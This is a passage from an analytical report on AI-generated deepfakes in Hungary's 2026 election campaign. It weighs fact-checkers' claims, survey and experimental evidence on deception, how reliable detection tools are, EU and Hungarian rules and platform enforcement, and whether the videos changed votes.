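Paternoster and Batista Cabanas had reported on 30 March that researchers linked the Euronews fake to Storm-1516, the Russian disinformation operation. GFCN could reasonably have left this out if it had only wanted to show that the video was fake. Showing that Magyar never said the words doesn't require knowing who made the video, and attributions are less certain than a comparison with the original recording.

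But GFCN also said that manipulation "originated from across the political spectrum," which is a claim about who was responsible. The researchers attributed two of GFCN's three examples to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that is not part of Hungary's political spectrum. If they are right, those two examples do not support GFCN's conclusion.

The case for leaving out Fidesz's videos is weaker. Lakmusz had also passed over Fidesz's two best-known clips because they were obviously AI-generated. But that reason does not apply to the pension deepfake of Magyar, which was as realistic as the Ellenszél clips and had more plays than any of them.

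GFCN ended its analysis by urging fact-checkers to examine anonymous disinformation and public officials' statements with equal rigour. That is good advice, but none of the examples TASS reported is a statement by a public official. Viktor Orbán's post of the von der Leyen telephone video would have been an obvious one to include.

The election observers did look at what officials said. ODIHR attributed the campaign's "divisive and fear-mongering rhetoric" to the ruling party, and counted the government's unsubstantiated claims of foreign interference as part of that rhetoric.

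### How can accurate examples mislead?

TASS's report describes two anonymous fakes that attacked Magyar and one set of AI videos that attacked Fidesz voters. The only Hungarian organisation it identifies as a producer of AI disinformation is Ellenszél. A reader who knew nothing else about the campaign would learn that every side was involved but would have no reason to suspect that one side did much more than the others.

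Ellenszél's videos received only 1 to 2 per cent of the plays Political Capital counted for Ellenszél, Fidesz and NEM combined. Ellenszél is nevertheless GFCN's only example with a known Hungarian publisher.

GFCN could create this impression without misreporting any video. It chose a few real cases, left out where two of them probably came from, and drew a conclusion about the whole campaign. Checking each example separately would not reveal the problem. A reader would have to compare the examples with a broader survey of the campaign, such as Political Capital's study, which discusses Ellenszél's videos alongside those of Fidesz and NEM.

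Fülöp and Teczár criticised Ellenszél too, but they told readers about the state-backed campaign on Fidesz's side as well.

GFCN correctly exposed two videos that researchers attribute to a Russian operation, which may seem odd given its founders, and it deserves some credit for that. But other fact-checkers had already disproved both videos and the election was over, so GFCN had little to lose by agreeing with them. The correct examples also made the rest of its analysis look more reliable.

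The pattern also fits GFCN's earlier work. The EUvsDisinfo article that Res Publica republished had noted in 2025 that GFCN's information was "often not necessarily wrong", but that the network avoided Russian topics. Stephen Hutchings, a professor of Russian studies at the University of Manchester, told Rosauro that much of the network's output seemed intended to rebut Western accusations of Kremlin interference. An account of the Hungarian election that accuses all sides of cheating and omits Russia would serve that purpose, though there is no direct evidence of intent. Someone who collected a few examples from English-language fact-checks and preferred not to mention Russia could have written much the same account.

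## How convincing were the fakes?

Lakmusz and Political Capital studied much of the same material but disagreed about how deceptive it was. According to EDMO's summary shortly before the vote, Lakmusz thought that people could recognise most of the government side's AI content fairly easily and that it therefore had little power to deceive. Demény and colleagues, writing for Political Capital, emphasised how many Hungarians had been unsure about a video or fallen for one. They wrote that a survey had confirmed that the videos' impact "was massive in the campaign".

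Global Voices wrote in early April that many citizens could not tell AI-generated pictures from fact. Its main example was the belief that Tisza had a secret tax plan. This is weak evidence, because voters could have got that belief from the forged programme, a poster or the government's questionnaire without seeing an AI video. MCC Brussels (2026), a think tank close to Orbán's government, objected on 12 March to claims that AI content had created "an exceptional democratic emergency", and complained that such claims often came without evidence. The complaint had some merit at the time, because Political Capital's survey did not begin until eleven days later.

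### Which fakes could pass for real?

The campaign's fakes differed so much in realism and labelling that a general verdict on them means little.

| Fake | What it looked like | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's telephone call | A scene from a film | In Orbán's caption; none on NEM's copy |
| The soldier's execution | A lifelike scene from a film | Sources disagree |
| Johnny Depp on electricity prices | A real actor in an absurd role | Yes |
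| István Kapitány's distorted sentence | A real statement | Yes, but easy to miss |
| A Tisza activist sending people to Fidesz's stall | A real incident | Visible in Facebook's app, not in a browser |
| Magyar's pension speech | A real speech | None |
| Magyar smashing a cardboard Orbán | A real rally | None on the Fidesz group's post |
| The van full of cash and gold | News photographs | None |
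| BrüsszelÜzem's reports on Magyar's temper | Television news | None |
| Ellenszél's voters abroad | Street interviews | None on at least one, according to the GFCN |

Lakmusz's judgement fits the telephone call, the execution and most of what people watched. In Political Capital's list of prominent videos, the pension speech and the cardboard figure account for less than 1 per cent of the Fidesz side's 91 million plays. Lakmusz did not claim that every fake was obvious. EDMO described the pension speech and the van pictures as more realistic and therefore more deceptive.

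Demény and colleagues called the execution video "fully realistic", while Fülöp and Teczár of Lakmusz counted it among videos that were "easily recognizable as AI". They were probably judging different things. The soldier and the girl look lifelike, but the clip cuts between a home and a battlefield and ends with a narrator asking for votes, so few viewers would take it for a recording of a real killing. Even a viewer who mistook the people for actors would know the scene was staged.

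But fact-checkers study such clips closely, while most voters see them for a few seconds. Neither organisation reported showing the videos to a sample of ordinary Hungarians and asking what they thought they were watching. Political Capital's survey is the nearest substitute for such a test.

### What Hungarians said about AI videos

The polling company Medián interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone between 23 and 26 March 2026. According to the Hungarian edition of Political Capital's study, Medián weighted the answers with census data to match the adult population by sex, age, education and type of settlement. With a sample of this size, results for all adults have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

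| Answer | Who the figure covers | Share | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen a political video on social media that they believed was AI-made or manipulated | All adults | 73% | 73% |
| Saw such videos at least "fairly often" | Those who had seen one | 71% | 52% |
| Had been unsure whether a video was real | Those who had seen one | 52% | 38% |
| Had believed a video and later learned it was AI-made or manipulated | Unclear | 37% | 37% or 27% |
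| Thought they could recognise such videos | All adults | 63% | 63% |
| Thought the average user could | All adults | 14% | 14% |
| Found their use in politics entirely unacceptable | All adults | 90% | 90% |

Among Tisza supporters, 88 per cent said they had seen such a video, compared with 53 per cent of Fidesz supporters. Younger and better-educated people were also more likely to say they had, while sex and type of settlement made little difference.

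People's confidence in their ability to recognise AI videos followed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, people aged 18 to 29 rated themselves 4.3 on average, and people aged 65 and over rated themselves below 3. Tisza supporters averaged more than 4 and Fidesz supporters 3.2.

Only 3 per cent of adults found the political use of such videos even somewhat acceptable, though people can disapprove of a video and still believe it. In an earlier Publicus Institute poll for the newspaper Népszava, 81 per cent agreed that deceiving people with fake videos was election fraud, including 69 per cent of Fidesz voters, according to Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI* (2025). That statement is hard to disagree with because it includes the word "deceiving". Medián's question, as Political Capital reports it, was about AI-made or manipulated videos in general,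 so its 90 per cent is more striking.

### 37 per cent of whom?

Political Capital's publications are inconsistent about whether the 37 per cent who had believed a fake are a share of all respondents or only of those exposed. The English edition's summary gives the figure straight after the 52 per cent of "those exposed", as if both covered the same people. The main text gives it as "37% of respondents".

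The 37 per cent figure probably refers to all adults. In the main text of both editions, the 71 and 52 per cent figures are expressly limited to people who had seen such videos, but the 37 per cent figure is not. The Hungarian edition, published four weeks later, also refers to "respondents" in its summary. This isn't proof, because "respondents" could loosely mean the people who were asked that question. If only those who had seen a political AI video answered it, the share of all adults would be 0.37 × 0.73, or 27 per cent.

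Hungary has roughly eight million adults, so the two readings correspond to about three million people and just over two million. Neither figure measures how many people Fidesz's videos fooled, because the answer, as Demény and colleagues report it, refers to "a video" and doesn't mention politics, a party or the campaign. Someone who once believed a fake clip of an animal or a celebrity could truthfully have said yes.

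### What the survey could not count

People can report having believed a fake only if they later found out it was fake. Someone who saw the pension speech, believed it and never learned the truth would have answered no. If they had seen no other suspicious video, they would also be missing from the 73 per cent. Some people may also have been embarrassed to tell an interviewer that a video had fooled them. For both reasons, the survey probably undercounted the people who had ever believed a fake.

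This also makes the gap between the parties hard to interpret. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer AI videos, perhaps because many of them are older and use social media less. Or they may have seen just as many and recognised fewer, which would fit their lower confidence. Some may also have been reluctant to describe their own party's videos as AI-made or manipulated. Suspicious Tisza supporters, meanwhile, could have counted real footage, because the question was about videos that people *believed* were AI-made.

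In the same poll, 78 per cent of Fidesz voters believed to some extent that Ukraine, with help from the EU and NATO, was trying to draw Hungary into the war, according to Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal*. Among all adults, 62 per cent rejected the idea. Only 53 per cent of Fidesz supporters said they had seen a political AI video, so at least a quarter of Fidesz supporters believed the claim without knowingly having seen one. They may have got it from television, posters or speeches, or from videos they did not recognise as AI.

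In Medián's survey, 63 per cent of respondents trusted their own ability to spot fakes, but only 14 per cent trusted the average user's. Demény and colleagues concluded that people overestimated themselves. Medián did not test anyone's ability, however, so respondents might have been right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else.

Tests with real and fake videos make overconfidence the more likely explanation. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), participants were 77.6 per cent confident on average but judged only 65.6 per cent of the videos correctly. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a research review, cites an experiment in which people did no better than chance and still overestimated their ability. Neither result shows how overconfident people were in Hungary, where they saw different videos and often knew which party had posted them.

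### Can a fake work on people who recognise it?

Both organisations thought that a video could influence people who knew it was fake. The most direct recent test is *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* by University of Bristol psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

The first two worked like this:

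1. American participants read a short introduction to John Carter, an invented local government official.
2. Some of them saw a warning that the next video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".
3. They watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which Carter admits taking a bribe. The researchers had made the deepfake by putting one actor's face on another's body.
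4. They rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), and explained why.

A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. This showed how guilty Carter seemed to people who had not heard the confession.

In the first experiment, people who had seen the warning gave Carter an average guilt score of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The third experiment used British participants and a different story, in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. This time, generative AI produced the whole deepfake. The table shows how many people thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

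| Experiment | Fake, no warning | Fake, specific warning | Warned and knew it was fake | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | Not tested | 53% | 54% | 12% |
| 2: bribe | 86% | 47% | 45% | 10% |
| 3: eating meat | 88% | 56% | 50% | Not tested |

(In the second experiment, the people who knew the video was fake include some who had seen only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

In the second experiment, the warning removed about half of the video's effect, measured against the control group. But around half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still used it as evidence of guilt.

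These results may overstate the effect outside an experiment. John Carter does not exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him except what the fake showed. Some may have treated the task as a story and answered that, within the story, he took the bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although none of the written explanations suggested this confusion. The groups were also small. In the second experiment, only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. And the researchers excluded anyone who could not answer a question about the video's content, whereas many Facebook users scroll past a clip before it ends.

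Hungarians already had strong opinions about Magyar. A Tisza supporter could easily dismiss a fake confession by him, while a Fidesz supporter might accept it more readily than a stranger would accept one by Carter. The experiments are most relevant to the pension speech and the Kapitány video, in which a politician appears to reveal his own views, and less relevant to the execution clip, which contains no confession.

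Other research supports the general finding. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes another recent experiment, in which a fake witness accused someone of a crime. Giving viewers more reasons to distrust the witness did not make a deepfake warning more effective.

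Fakes are somewhat less persuasive, however, when people recognise them. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that visible deepfake errors made a video's message less credible. Labels can also help, and *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found that they helped most with viewers who disliked the person in the video. If the same was true in Hungary, clear labels on the fakes of Magyar would have helped Fidesz supporters most.

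The war videos more likely worked through emotion. Before the campaign's best-known clips appeared, the communication researcher Petra Aczél told AFP that she expected some people to believe even a labelled video with visible glitches "because they have an emotional reaction to it". After the vote, Fülöp and Teczár made the more modest claim that the frightening images had stayed with viewers for some time. That seems right, but a survey asking whether a video was real would not detect it. The experiment *Beyond Credibility* was designed with this problem in mind, and measured its 802 participants' false beliefs and their opinions of the politician as well as how credible they found a video.

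### Did anyone dismiss real footage as fake?

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss an embarrassing real recording as one of them, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". In the United States in 2025, for example, the president called a video from the White House AI-generated after his own staff had said it was real, according to *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026).

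Demény and colleagues warned of the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss genuine evidence as fake, but gave no Hungarian example, and none of the campaign's best-documented disputes clearly fits. The pension speech and the 600-page programme really were fakes, and the objection to Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi's recording was that someone had cut it, not that AI had made it. The nearest case is the Kremlin spokesman's suggestion that the *Financial Times* had relied on "a fake", but he meant a document and did not blame AI.

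One reason for the lack of cases may be that politicians rarely needed to dismiss real recordings as fake. Much of the dispute was about public statements by Magyar and his colleagues, and full recordings of these often existed. The excuse is more useful against a secret recording with no second copy.

A more general loss of trust is harder to rule out. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants watched the real video of Carter's confession after a general warning that deepfakes exist. They were not significantly more likely than unwarned viewers to call it a deepfake, but their average guilt score was lower (1.49 instead of 2.18). When the researchers falsely told others that this real video was a deepfake, the share who found Carter guilty because of it fell from 90 to 66 per cent. In the third experiment, the same false warning had no clear effect. General talk about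 AI fakes might therefore have made some Hungarians give real footage less weight, but Medián did not ask about this in its survey, and the 52 per cent who had been unsure about a video may simply have been careful.

### Spotting fakes by eye and by software

European fact-checkers published a multilingual guide to AI fakes before the 2024 European elections. The Hungarian version, by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2024), tells readers to listen for mechanical speech without pauses or breathing, and to check whether a person blinks naturally and whether the lips match the sound. It also recommends checking pictures for flawless skin, blurred backgrounds and extra fingers.

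Some of these signs were still visible in 2026, for instance in the blinking of BrüsszelÜzem's presenters. But they disappear as the software improves, and knowing about them may not help much. In *Unmasking Illusions*, people who had been warned about typical errors did no better than people who had not. Clark and Lewandowsky also cite research that found people are worse at noticing deepfakes on a phone and when they agree with the content. Both conditions would have applied to many Fidesz supporters who came across the pension speech on Facebook.

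Context was often more useful than visual glitches for identifying fakes. Comparing the AI pictures of the Ukrainian couriers' arrest with the government's own photographs showed that they were fake, and would have done so even if the hands and faces had looked perfect.

Detection software scores each clip and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The program Hive gave BrüsszelÜzem's presenters and guests 100 per cent, the top of its scale. To find out how often Hive is right about clips with that score, someone would have to collect many of them and count how many were really AI-generated.

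Cakiroglu and colleagues tested other detectors on political video, using 10,800 AI-generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, parliaments and protests. Their main measure was the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The published detectors, which their developers had not trained specifically on political video, achieved between 0.448 and 0.781, so the worst did slightly worse than guessing.

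They also raised too many false alarms. The researchers had set the thresholds so that the detectors should wrongly flag 5 per cent of real clips, but on political footage they flagged between 10.6 and 15.1 per cent. Suppose a fact-checker runs such a detector on 1,000 political clips, of which 100 are AI-generated:

- It wrongly flags between 95 and 136 of the 900 real clips.
- Even if it catches all 100 fakes, between 49 and 58 per cent of its alarms are about real footage.

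A detector built by the same researchers did much better, scoring 0.941. Hive, a commercial program, may also be better than the published detectors, so these figures do not show that it was wrong about BrüsszelÜzem. The test used fully AI-generated clips from freely available models, while several Hungarian fakes combined real footage with an AI voice. People can deliberately fool detectors by making tiny changes to a video's pixels, which can hide a fake or make real footage look AI-generated.

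The Slovak version of the fact-checkers' guide had already warned, as EFCSN put it in 2024, that detection tools were not sufficient by themselves. In Hungary, original recordings were enough to settle the cases of the "senile grandpa" report and Ruszin-Szendi's sentence. Invented people are harder to check because there is no original to compare them with. Fact-checkers could search for the scientist in BrüsszelÜzem's report because he had a name and a profession. Ellenszél's voters had no public record to look up, so glitches and detection scores mattered more. If a detector had wrongly flagged an interview with a real anonymous voter, the mistake would have been hard to prove unless that person came forward.

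## What rules applied, and were they enforced?

On polling day, neither Hungarian nor EU law required a party to label an AI video. Laws on defamation, political advertising and large online platforms already applied, but they mostly worked slowly or did not fit the videos that most people saw. Global Voices was therefore only partly right when it wrote that the election fell into a "grey zone" of AI regulation.

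| Rule | In force on 12 April 2026? | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian Criminal Code, section 226/A | Yes | Do not make false recordings that could damage someone's reputation |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, since February 2025 | Do not use AI systems that manipulate people and cause significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No, only from 2 August 2026 | Disclose deepfakes |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | No | Control the risks of AI systems meant to influence elections |
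| EU political advertising regulation | Yes, since 10 October 2025 | Show who paid for a political ad |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Yes | Very large platforms must reduce systemic risks |

### False recordings in Hungarian law

Hungarian law treats AI as a tool. Demény and colleagues explain that courts ask whether someone broke the law, whatever software they used, so a defamatory AI video is defamation like any other. Parties and private individuals don't have to label AI content. Media companies must provide accurate information, but they don't have to say that a picture or an interview is AI-generated.

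Section 226/A of the Criminal Code, the nearest thing Hungary has to a deepfake law, makes it a crime to create a false audio or video recording that could damage someone's reputation, and section 226/B makes it a crime to publish one. The pension deepfake looks like a good test of these provisions because Magyar never gave the speech. A defence lawyer could still argue that the video did not harm his reputation in the legal sense, because there is nothing disgraceful about wanting to tax some pensions.

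On 29 October 2025, the day after Balázs Orbán posted the video, Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint, Reuters reported. It is unclear what happened next. In April 2026, Demény and colleagues still cited only the report of his announcement.

Even a successful prosecution would probably have come too late to help voters. Civil courts acted faster on the forged Tisza programme, but that case involved a named publisher. Daily News Hungary reported a first ruling in January.

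Campaign finance law did little to identify the people paying for such material. According to ODIHR, the law does not explicitly regulate campaigning by third parties such as NEM, and nobody monitors this campaigning before the election. Parliament had also abolished spending limits in June 2025. An amendment that December banned some foreign-funded campaigning, but its wording left people unsure which activities were banned. When a civil society group asked about Fidesz's Digital Civic Circles, the State Audit Office replied that it had no suspicion of foreign funding.

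In a December assessment of threats to the election, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) warned that the governing side was increasingly using AI-generated disinformation and that the financing of online campaigning was far from transparent.

### What would the AI Act have changed?

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Article 5, which was already in force by the election, prohibits AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The execution video arguably did this, since its makers wanted to frighten people into voting for Fidesz.

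That argument would be hard to win. The ban concerns AI systems, but the video is content that people made with a general-purpose system. A regulator would also have to show that the video had impaired viewers' ability to make an informed decision and caused significant harm.

The Act classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk but does not ban them. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. These rules would probably not have covered the Hungarian videos, because a video generator that people also use for advertisements and birthday greetings is not intended to influence elections. The rules also did not yet apply in April. Demény and colleagues gave 2 August 2026 as the rules' starting date, and the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, possibly until December 2027.

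Article 50, on transparency, is more relevant. It did start on 2 August 2026, as Népszava's *Új uniós AI-szabályok* (2026) confirmed a few days later. PCWPlus' *Vasárnaptól jelölni kell az AI-val készült tartalmakat az EU-ban* describes two main duties. Companies that provide AI systems must mark the content in a machine-readable way, such as with embedded metadata. People who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, and the Commission has designed icons they can use. The duty extends beyond technology companies, as Euronews' *Új uniós AI-szabályok a mindennapi felhasználókra is vonatkoznak* (2026) notes in its headline, although the Act exempts purely personal use.

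AI-generated content counts as a deepfake under the Act only if it resembles a real person, object, place or event and looks authentic. The table applies that definition to the campaign's best-known fakes. The classifications are interpretations of the Act, since no court has ruled on the clips.

| Fake | Real person or event? | Looks authentic? | Label required under Article 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
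| Magyar's pension speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magyar smashing a cardboard Orbán | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ripost's pictures of the bank van | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Von der Leyen's telephone call | Yes | Hardly | Doubtful |
| Ellenszél's voters abroad | No, invented people | Yes | Doubtful |
| The soldier's execution | No, invented people | Hardly | Probably not |
| NEM's fox cartoon | No | No | No |

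If Hungary had voted in September instead of April, the law would have required labels on the most deceptive fakes but perhaps not on the most widely viewed ones.

The forged Tisza programme shows another limit. Article 50 also covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has edited it and taken responsibility for it. A newspaper that publishes a forgery under its own editorial control could rely on that exception. The forger would be unlikely to label a supposed Tisza document as AI-generated.

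The EU has decided to ban sexual deepfakes but still requires only a label on political ones. Euronews' *Hatékony lesz-e az Unió tilalma a szexuális deepfake tartalmak ellen?* (2026) discussed in early December how well the ban would work.

### What did the European Commission do?

The political advertising regulation was not written to address deepfakes, but it requires a political ad to show who paid for it, which election it concerns and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. This information would have been useful to voters who saw NEM's videos. However, Meta and Google responded to the regulation by banning political ads. Advertisers who wanted to evade the ban had to pretend their ads were not political, and then had no reason to provide the details.

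The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms used by at least a tenth of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. It does not require them to label or remove any particular deepfake. A voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation calls for companies to look for deepfakes proactively and warn users about them.

The Commission is the main supervisor of such platforms. The OECD reports that it criticised Orbán's telephone video in February. This is its best-documented response to the AI videos, but it was not a legal step. The criticism was also awkward because the video showed the Commission's own president. Fidesz could easily present any stronger action as further proof that Brussels was interfering.

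An individual complained to EU authorities on 23 February about the execution video. The complaint cited the DSA and called the video "emotional terror" that threatened the integrity of the election. ODIHR mentions the complaint but no decision on it.

The Code of Conduct also provides for a Rapid Response System, in which fact-checkers and researchers flag harmful content to a platform during an election. The platform decides whether to remove it. EDMO's Hungarian branch, which includes Lakmusz and Political Capital, took part. Nobody published interim findings before the vote, so it is hard to tell how much AI content the system handled.

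### What did the Hungarian authorities do?

Hungary's media regulator, NMHH, coordinates the DSA's application there. It told ODIHR that it had no legal duty to look for disinformation or foreign interference on its own initiative. It also could not impose penalties on very large platforms. People could complain to NMHH, but it expected them to use the platform's own complaint procedure first, and it did not report accepting any complaints during the election period. It said it had found no incident that required a crisis response.

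NMHH met other state bodies in the summer of 2025 to agree on crisis procedures, and consulted four large platforms on 5 March 2026. But the main institutions held no regular meetings during the campaign and published nothing about what they were doing. On 18 March, the Sovereignty Protection Office announced its own investigation into Facebook without consulting NMHH.

The National Election Commission received 62 complaints about social media content, 14 of them about the same AI-generated video. ODIHR does not identify the video or say how those cases ended, but it criticised the lack of action on complaints about the online campaign in general. It also found that the commission refused to consider half of all pre-election cases on technical grounds, often with questionable reasoning.

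ODIHR's observers found that politicians had used generative AI to spread "domestic disinformation" and discredit their opponents. The people the observers interviewed worried more about manipulation from inside Hungary than from abroad. The civil assessment that Political Capital (2026) helped to compile also noted extensive use of AI.

Stronger powers for NMHH might not have helped. Orbán's majority had chosen the regulator's leaders, who could have used the power to order deletions against the opposition. But NMHH could already warn voters about deepfakes and explain where to report them, and ODIHR criticised the authorities for doing too little of this.

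### The platforms' own rules

With no legal duty to label AI content, much depended on the platforms. Demény and colleagues compared their policies:

| Platform | Rule on AI content | Examples from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | Adds an "AI info" label if it detects AI or the uploader discloses it | No label on the pension speech |
| TikTok | Creators must label AI content; bans fakes that imitate authoritative sources or misrepresent public figures | Hunywood used labels, BrüsszelÜzem did not |
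| YouTube | Creators must disclose AI content when uploading; removes videos that misrepresent a candidate, even with a label | None documented |

YouTube's rule is the strictest on paper, because it prohibits false videos of candidates even if they are labelled. TikTok's rule clearly covered BrüsszelÜzem's invented news anchors. Meta's system depended largely on uploaders being honest, and Demény and colleagues cite investigations suggesting that most AI content had no label.

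Some creators disclosed their use of AI, but only at the end of a caption. EFCSN (2026), the European fact-checkers' network, pointed out that Facebook hides the end of a long caption until the user clicks "see more". A party can therefore say that it was open about using AI even though many viewers never see the label.

One case shows how Meta applied its rules. On 4 November 2025, a Facebook page posted an eight-second AI video of Magyar in an exaggerated rage. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) describes what followed. (The board is a body that Meta set up to review its decisions on content.)

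1. Over the next three weeks, 209 users reported the video.
2. On 24 November, Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision left the video online without a label.
3. The user who had made the report appealed to the board.
4. The board announced on 23 April 2026, eleven days after the election, that it would take the case.
5. The person who had posted the video deleted it, and on 12 May the board dropped the case.

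Meta argued in *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) that the video seemed intended as comedy and was therefore unlikely to create a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public. This is reasonable, since nearly half of the video's 3,000 reactions were laughing emojis and the voice did not sound like Magyar's. But some viewers may have laughed because they believed the outburst was real.

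Meta also told the board, less convincingly, that the video appeared "well in advance of a critical event", meaning the election. The main parties had been campaigning since mid-2025, according to ODIHR. The same reasoning would also have excused the pension deepfake, which Balázs Orbán had posted a week earlier.

EFCSN wanted Meta to label realistic AI content whenever there was a reasonable risk that it would mislead many people, even if it was a joke or the election was far away. It also identified the publisher as István Szakács, an influencer associated with Megafon, and asked the board to examine whether anyone had paid for such posts. Meta does not allow candidates or parties to use paid partnerships with creators.

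The board might have agreed about the label. In an earlier case, it accepted Meta's decision to leave a manipulated protest video online but said Meta should have added a "High-Risk" label, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.

### Makers and distributors

The AI Act regulates people who develop or use AI, but not explicitly those who help to distribute the results. For a deepfake on Facebook, the duties since August 2026 are roughly these:

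- The company that provides the AI model must put a machine-readable mark in the file.
- The person who makes the deepfake must disclose that it is AI-generated.
- Someone who receives the finished video and posts it has no clear duty under the AI Act, although defamation law may apply.
- Facebook must reduce systemic risks under the DSA, but it has no specific duty to label this video.

NEM posted the telephone video without disclosing the use of AI. If someone else had made the video, NEM could have argued that it was only a distributor.

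The machine-readable mark should close part of this gap, because a platform could read it and add a visible label automatically. EFCSN supports such marks but warned that they do not yet ensure reliable labelling. It also knew of no technology that could reliably detect AI content without them.

Demény and colleagues want binding rules that make distributors take sufficient steps to identify AI content. They also want platforms to monitor the largest political accounts, at least during campaigns. Such monitoring would take fairly few resources and would have covered Orbán, Fidesz and probably NEM, but not small anonymous pages such as "Not Our War".

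Other countries are moving in the same direction. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) collected 409 laws, policies and proposals from around the world on false or harmful online information. The number introduced each year rose from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025, and governments increasingly hold platforms responsible, not only individual users. The paper also found that results depend on whether institutions can enforce the rules, which was a large part of Hungary's problem.

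### Which reforms would help?

Magyar's government plans to use criminal law against some AI content. Dömös (2026), in *Törvény büntetné itthon a problémás AI-videókat*, reported in June that the government's autumn programme included a bill on AI content due in November. The bill would ban making or publishing AI content that is manipulative or "otherwise offensive", and add these bans to the existing rules on crimes and minor offences.

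Covering publishers as well as makers is sensible. But a ban on offensive content could also prohibit satire, including the videos that mocked Fidesz, and Tisza has enough seats to pass such a law alone. In their article for EDMO, Political Capital's researchers suggested a better approach, which would concentrate on deepfakes that show opponents without their consent and are meant to mislead voters about what those opponents say or plan.

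The same article recommends mandatory labels. Labels restrict speech very little, but Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest they would only weaken a deepfake's effect. They also do nothing about real footage that someone has cut.

A consent rule would go further by letting people demand the removal of deepfakes that show them. Denmark's government was only introducing such a bill in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Dánia törvényjavaslatot nyújt be az emberek arcának és hangjának védelmére* (2026), although the EDMO article presents Denmark as a model and describes its rules as if they were already in force. The bill would allow satire and political criticism, unless they amount to disinformation that seriously endangers others.

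Magyar could have used such a law against the pension deepfake, but Balázs Orbán would surely have called the video political criticism. A court would then have had to decide whether a false statement about pensions seriously endangers anyone. The law would have been no use against the execution video or Ellenszél's interviews, because the people in them do not exist.

Italy's parties signed a voluntary code on campaign deepfakes proposed by the fact-checking organisation Facta. A voluntary code avoids the danger of a government deciding what its critics may publish, and public opinion might help enforce it, since Hungarians overwhelmingly reject AI videos in politics. But it only works if the main offender signs and follows it. It would also have to cover proxy organisations such as NEM, or a party could sign and leave the deepfakes to its proxies.

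The most promising proposal for Hungary is to exclude unlabelled deepfakes from paid promotion. People could still post them, but platforms could not take money to promote them, and NEM's videos reached most of their audience through advertising. Enforcement would still be difficult, since EDMO found that hundreds of political ads got past Meta's ban. The rule would also not cover the fox cartoon, which is not a deepfake, and labelled attack videos could still run as ads on any platform that accepts political advertising.

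## Did AI-generated content change any votes?

AI videos that reached millions of Hungarians very likely changed a few votes, but nobody has measured how many, or whether Fidesz gained more votes than it lost. The polls show no large or lasting gain for Fidesz after its best-known videos appeared. Nobody can work out the videos' effect from the election result, though many commentators have tried.

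### Why the result can't settle it

*Breaking the Spell* calls the campaign an "AI flop" because Orbán's AI offensive "failed to persuade". The review says Fidesz fell from 54.13 per cent in 2022 to 36.7 per cent, but the first figure is a party-list share and the second is a constituency share. Fidesz still lost heavily on the lists, where it fell to 38.6 per cent, a drop of 15.5 points rather than 17.4.

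Fidesz's defeat shows only that whatever it gained from the videos was too little to win. Tisza won the list vote among voters in Hungary by 19.4 points. If the videos had moved 2 per cent of these voters, or about 120,000 people, from Tisza to Fidesz, Tisza would have won by 23.4 points without them, and commentary on the result would have been much the same.

An effect of that size could still have decided some seats. The margin was less than three points in ten of the 106 constituencies, and Fidesz won seven of those. It won only ten constituencies in total, so a small gain from the videos, or from anything else in its campaign, could account for most of its wins.

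Political Capital drew the opposite conclusion from the same result, arguing that Fidesz's "substantial electoral support of 36%" suggested the campaign had a significant impact. But Fidesz had about that much support before most of the videos existed. Medián put it at 37 per cent in early March 2025, and the 21 Research Centre found the same in April. A year later Fidesz won 36.3 per cent of the list vote in Hungary. The party might have fallen further without the campaign, but the 36 per cent does not show that. The claim also covers the whole campaign, including posters and television. Writing for EDMO, Political Capital's researchers were more cautious and called AI-driven manipulation "only partially successful" in swaying public opinion.

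Fülöp and Teczár of Lakmusz reject both kinds of argument, writing that attributing an election outcome to the success or failure of disinformation is "empirically unprovable". People also vote on the economy and the candidates' personalities, and a false claim has to matter to them as well as convince them if it is to change their vote. For example, someone who still believes what Fidesz said about Ukraine may care more about the state of the hospitals.

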